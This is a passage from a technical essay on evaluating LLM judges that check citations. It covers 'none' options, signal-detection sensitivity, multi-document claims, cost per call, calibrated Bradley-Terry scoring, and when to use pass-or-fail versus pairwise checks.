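Removing the right answer from a multiple-choice question doesn't always make "none" correct. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed the right answer from 100 medical questions, and a clinician confirmed "none" as correct for only 68. On those 68, six models lost between 9 and 38 percentage points of accuracy. Likewise, if an evaluation removes the cited document from a set, the remaining documents may still support the claim.

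Newer models still make this mistake. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answers from 1,118 maths questions and let models abstain. GPT-5 picked a wrong option 11.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7% of the time. Not knowing the answer can't explain most of these errors, since the error rates were 10.2% and 19.4% on questions that each model had always solved in their original form.

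The wording of the instructions mattered much more than the stated penalty. Raising the penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to two points barely affected the results. Telling models to abstain if no listed option was valid, rather than only stating the penalty, cut wrong choices on questions the model could solve from 31% to 9% for Gemini 3.0 Flash and from 76% to 46% for GPT-4.1-nano.

A "none" option also makes judges reject right answers, so an evaluation has to measure both this error and the error of picking an answer when the right one is missing. Two of the 2026 studies measured both, and the signal detection formulas convert their results into judges' sensitivity to a missing right answer.

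| Test | Model | Chose "none" when the answer was missing | Chose "none" when it was present | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic science, from memory | ChatGPT Astra | 74% | 63% | 0.31 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 47% | 36% | 0.28 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 6% | 0.26 |
| QuALITY, with the passage | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 18% | 2.18 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 9% | 1.23 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 27% | 0.92 |

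On the Arctic questions, the models had very different thresholds for abstaining, but removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average across all eight models that Wilcox and colleagues tested. The questions were probably too hard to answer from memory, and the option read "I abstain from answering", which a model could choose either because it couldn't answer the question or because it had rejected every other option.

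Gemini 3.8 Flash did far better on QuALITY, where the prompt included the passage. A citation judge also has the text in its prompt, so the QuALITY results are probably the better guide, though the two tests differ in other ways too. Even on QuALITY, the best model wrongly chose "none" for nearly a fifth of the questions that had an answer.

Rejecting every option is harder when the options are similar. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), vision-language models did this almost perfectly when the wrong options came from unrelated subjects, but their performance collapsed when the options were similar. Five irrelevant documents are therefore an easy test of whether a judge can answer "none".

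Whether the option raises the total number of right decisions depends on how many claims lack support. Let *a*₀ be the accuracy on supported claims without the option, *a*₁ the accuracy on them with it, and *n* the share of unsupported claims for which the judge correctly says "none". The option helps if the share of unsupported claims is greater than

(*a*₀ − *a*₁) / (*a*₀ − *a*₁ + *n*)

For the judge with d′ = 1.5 and five documents, the strict cut-off of 1.64 gives *a*₀ = 0.65, *a*₁ = 0.42 and *n* = 0.77, so the option helps only if more than 23% of claims lack support. With the lenient cut-off of 0.75, it helps if more than about 11% lack support. An auditor may want the option even below these levels, because presenting an unsupported claim as supported is usually worse than sending a good citation for review.

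The option should say "None of these documents supports the claim", and the instructions should say that this may be the right answer. The option's wording can affect how often a model correctly chooses it. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini correctly rejected all the options 48% of the time when the last one read "None of the above" and 38% when it read "Answer not found".

### Several supporting documents

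If two documents support a claim equally well, even a perfect judge will pick the cited one only half of the time, so the blind selection rate understates the quality of the citations. When the judge picks another document, the check should therefore cover the cited one too. If both pass, the citation is fine and the evaluator has found an alternative source.

Removing near-duplicates beforehand reduces the problem. The judge can also list every document that supports the claim, but it then needs a threshold again for what counts as support. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) used this kind of prompt to investigate wrong answers to exam questions.

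A tie option is less clearly useful. In *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, Dietz and Yang let their judge declare ties when comparing system responses, and later found that this slightly reduced performance.

### Claims that need two documents

Suppose one document says Eastgate buses took 21 minutes before the lane opened, and another says they took 15 minutes afterwards. Together they support the claim of a six-minute improvement, but neither does alone, so the procedure would count a well-supported claim as unsupported.

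The simplest fix is to treat all the documents cited for a sentence as one bundle. The judge compares this bundle with others of the same size, then decides whether it supports the sentence. When a sentence cites two documents, the evaluator also checks each one alone. If the bundle supports the sentence but neither document does so alone, the sentence needs both.

If a claim needs two documents to support it and the writer cited only one, the evaluator has to search for the other. Five documents make ten possible pairs, so checking every pair is practical for the claims that got a "none", but not for large collections. The repeated selection that Alt and colleagues tested would take less computation.

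### Counting calls

The cost depends on the number of calls and the length of each prompt. This table is based on five documents of 300 tokens each, plus 200 tokens for the claim and instructions, and excludes the judge's output.

| Method | Calls per claim | Input tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate checks | 5 | 2,500 |
| One selection | 1 | 1,700 |
| Selection in five rotations | 5 | 8,500 |
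| Every pair in both orders | 20 | 16,000 |
| One selection and one check | 2 | 2,200 |
| Five rotations and one check | 6 | 9,000 |

One selection and one check use fewer tokens than five separate checks. For the 200 claims in the example, the evaluator would make 200 selections, then check the 200 cited documents and the 20 others that the judge preferred, for a total of 420 calls. Comparing every pair in both orders would take 4,000 calls. The evaluator can save calls by rotating the documents only for claims where the selection and the check disagree.

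Comparing every pair makes sense when the evaluator needs a full ranking. Microsoft's *Grader*, a tool for comparing two outputs, runs each comparison in both orders. With larger sets, the evaluator can skip most pairs. Dietz and Yang compared each response with only four others. For 50 documents, that would take at most 200 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders would take 2,450.

### Putting comparisons on a common scale

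If passage A beats passage B in 90% of comparisons, A's score under the Bradley-Terry formula given earlier is higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a passage that fully supports one claim can have the same score as the best of several poor passages for another claim.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, published in September 2026, solves this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to put people who sat different tests on one scale. Here, the documents correspond to the people and yes-or-no criteria to the test questions. The judge first compares the documents for each query, which gives their Bradley-Terry scores. It then answers the same five questions about every document. The easiest is whether the topic is related to the query, and the hardest is whether the document treats it in depth.

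The probability that document *i* passes criterion *c* for query *j* is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_c(τⱼθᵢ + αⱼ − β_c)))

Here θᵢ is the document's Bradley-Terry score. Each criterion has a difficulty β_c and a sharpness γ_c, which are the same for all queries. For each query, the program fits τⱼ, which stretches the scores, and αⱼ, which shifts them, to the judge's answers. If nearly every document for a query fails the criteria, αⱼ will be low, which lowers all the scores for that query.

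For example, suppose the best documents for two claims both have a Bradley-Terry score of 1.2. Let τ = 1 for both claims, α = 2 for the first and α = −2 for the second. The calibrated scores are then 3.2 and −0.8. If a criterion for full support has β = 1 and γ = 1, the first document has a 90% chance of passing it and the second has 14%. Calibration doesn't change the order of the documents within each claim, because τ is always positive.

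The researchers tested the method against 7,080 grades from 46 people. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 with raw Bradley-Terry scores to 0.795 after calibration. Comparisons still helped because the criteria alone left many documents tied.

This was a test of relevance, so checking citations would require different criteria. Possible criteria are that the document concerns the same event, covers the same time and place, supports the main fact, and supports every part of the claim as worded. The difficulty of the last criterion would serve as a threshold for all claims. That threshold would still need checking against human labels, since the method makes the judge's standard consistent but not necessarily right.

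The method also used 150 or more documents per query. Five documents and five criteria give only 25 answers for estimating a claim's τ and α, so the estimates could be poor. The method grades each document alone, so it doesn't help with claims that need two documents for support. For a small audit, the plain check is probably a better use of calls.

### The case for plain pass-or-fail checks

Some practitioners would not use comparisons to check support. Eugene Yan's survey, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, recommends direct scoring for objective questions such as faithfulness to a source, and pairwise comparison for subjective ones such as tone, coherence and persuasiveness. Yan argues that a response is either faithful to its context or not, so it makes little sense to ask which of two responses is more faithful. Yan also prefers judges that give yes-or-no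 answers, because they can be evaluated with error rates, which are easier to interpret than correlations.

Other practitioners give similar advice. *AI Evals*, on hamel.dev, recommends pass-or-fail judgments over ratings from 1 to 5, and *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, on the same site, lists uncalibrated 1-to-5 scales among common mistakes. OpenAI's guidance seems to support both absolute and comparative questions. According to *How to Choose Rating Scales for LLM Evaluation*, a guide from the vendor Twine, OpenAI advises that pass-or-fail judgments and pairwise comparisons are often more reliable than fine-grained scores.

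Yan's argument is right about the final decision, because comparing documents can't establish whether any of them supports the claim. The SummEval results also support Yan's argument, since comparison helped much less with consistency than with fluency or coherence. But an LLM judge can still answer a yes-or-no question badly. In a test Yan describes, GPT-3.5 recognised over 95% of consistent summaries but only 30–60% of inconsistent ones, which suggests a very lenient threshold. Comparison is also more practical for citations than for summaries. Yan points out that anyone who already has a consistent summary to compare with wouldn't need to judge another one. A citation checker, however, often has several possible sources to choose from.

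Either approach needs human labels. hamel.dev recommends labelling 100 to 200 examples of each type of failure and reserving 40–45% of them for a final test, ideally with 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures. A test set of this size is large enough to reveal a badly placed threshold but too small to measure a good one precisely. If the judge catches 90% of 40 unsupported citations, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. The failures should be as hard to detect as those in real use, because a judge whose threshold was set on easy failures will miss harder ones.

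### When to use each question

The choice depends on the decision the evaluator has to make.

| Decision | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject one citation | An absolute check, with a threshold set from human labels |
| Find the best source for a claim | Selection with a "none" option, then a check of the winner |
| Find out whether a system cites the best of its documents | Blind selection, plus a check of every cited document |
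| Compare the average support rates of two systems | The same absolute check for both, on the same topics |
| Choose between two sources that both pass | A pairwise prompt in both orders |
| Rank documents across many claims | Comparisons calibrated with shared yes-or-no criteria |
| Judge a claim that rests on several documents | An absolute check of all of them together |
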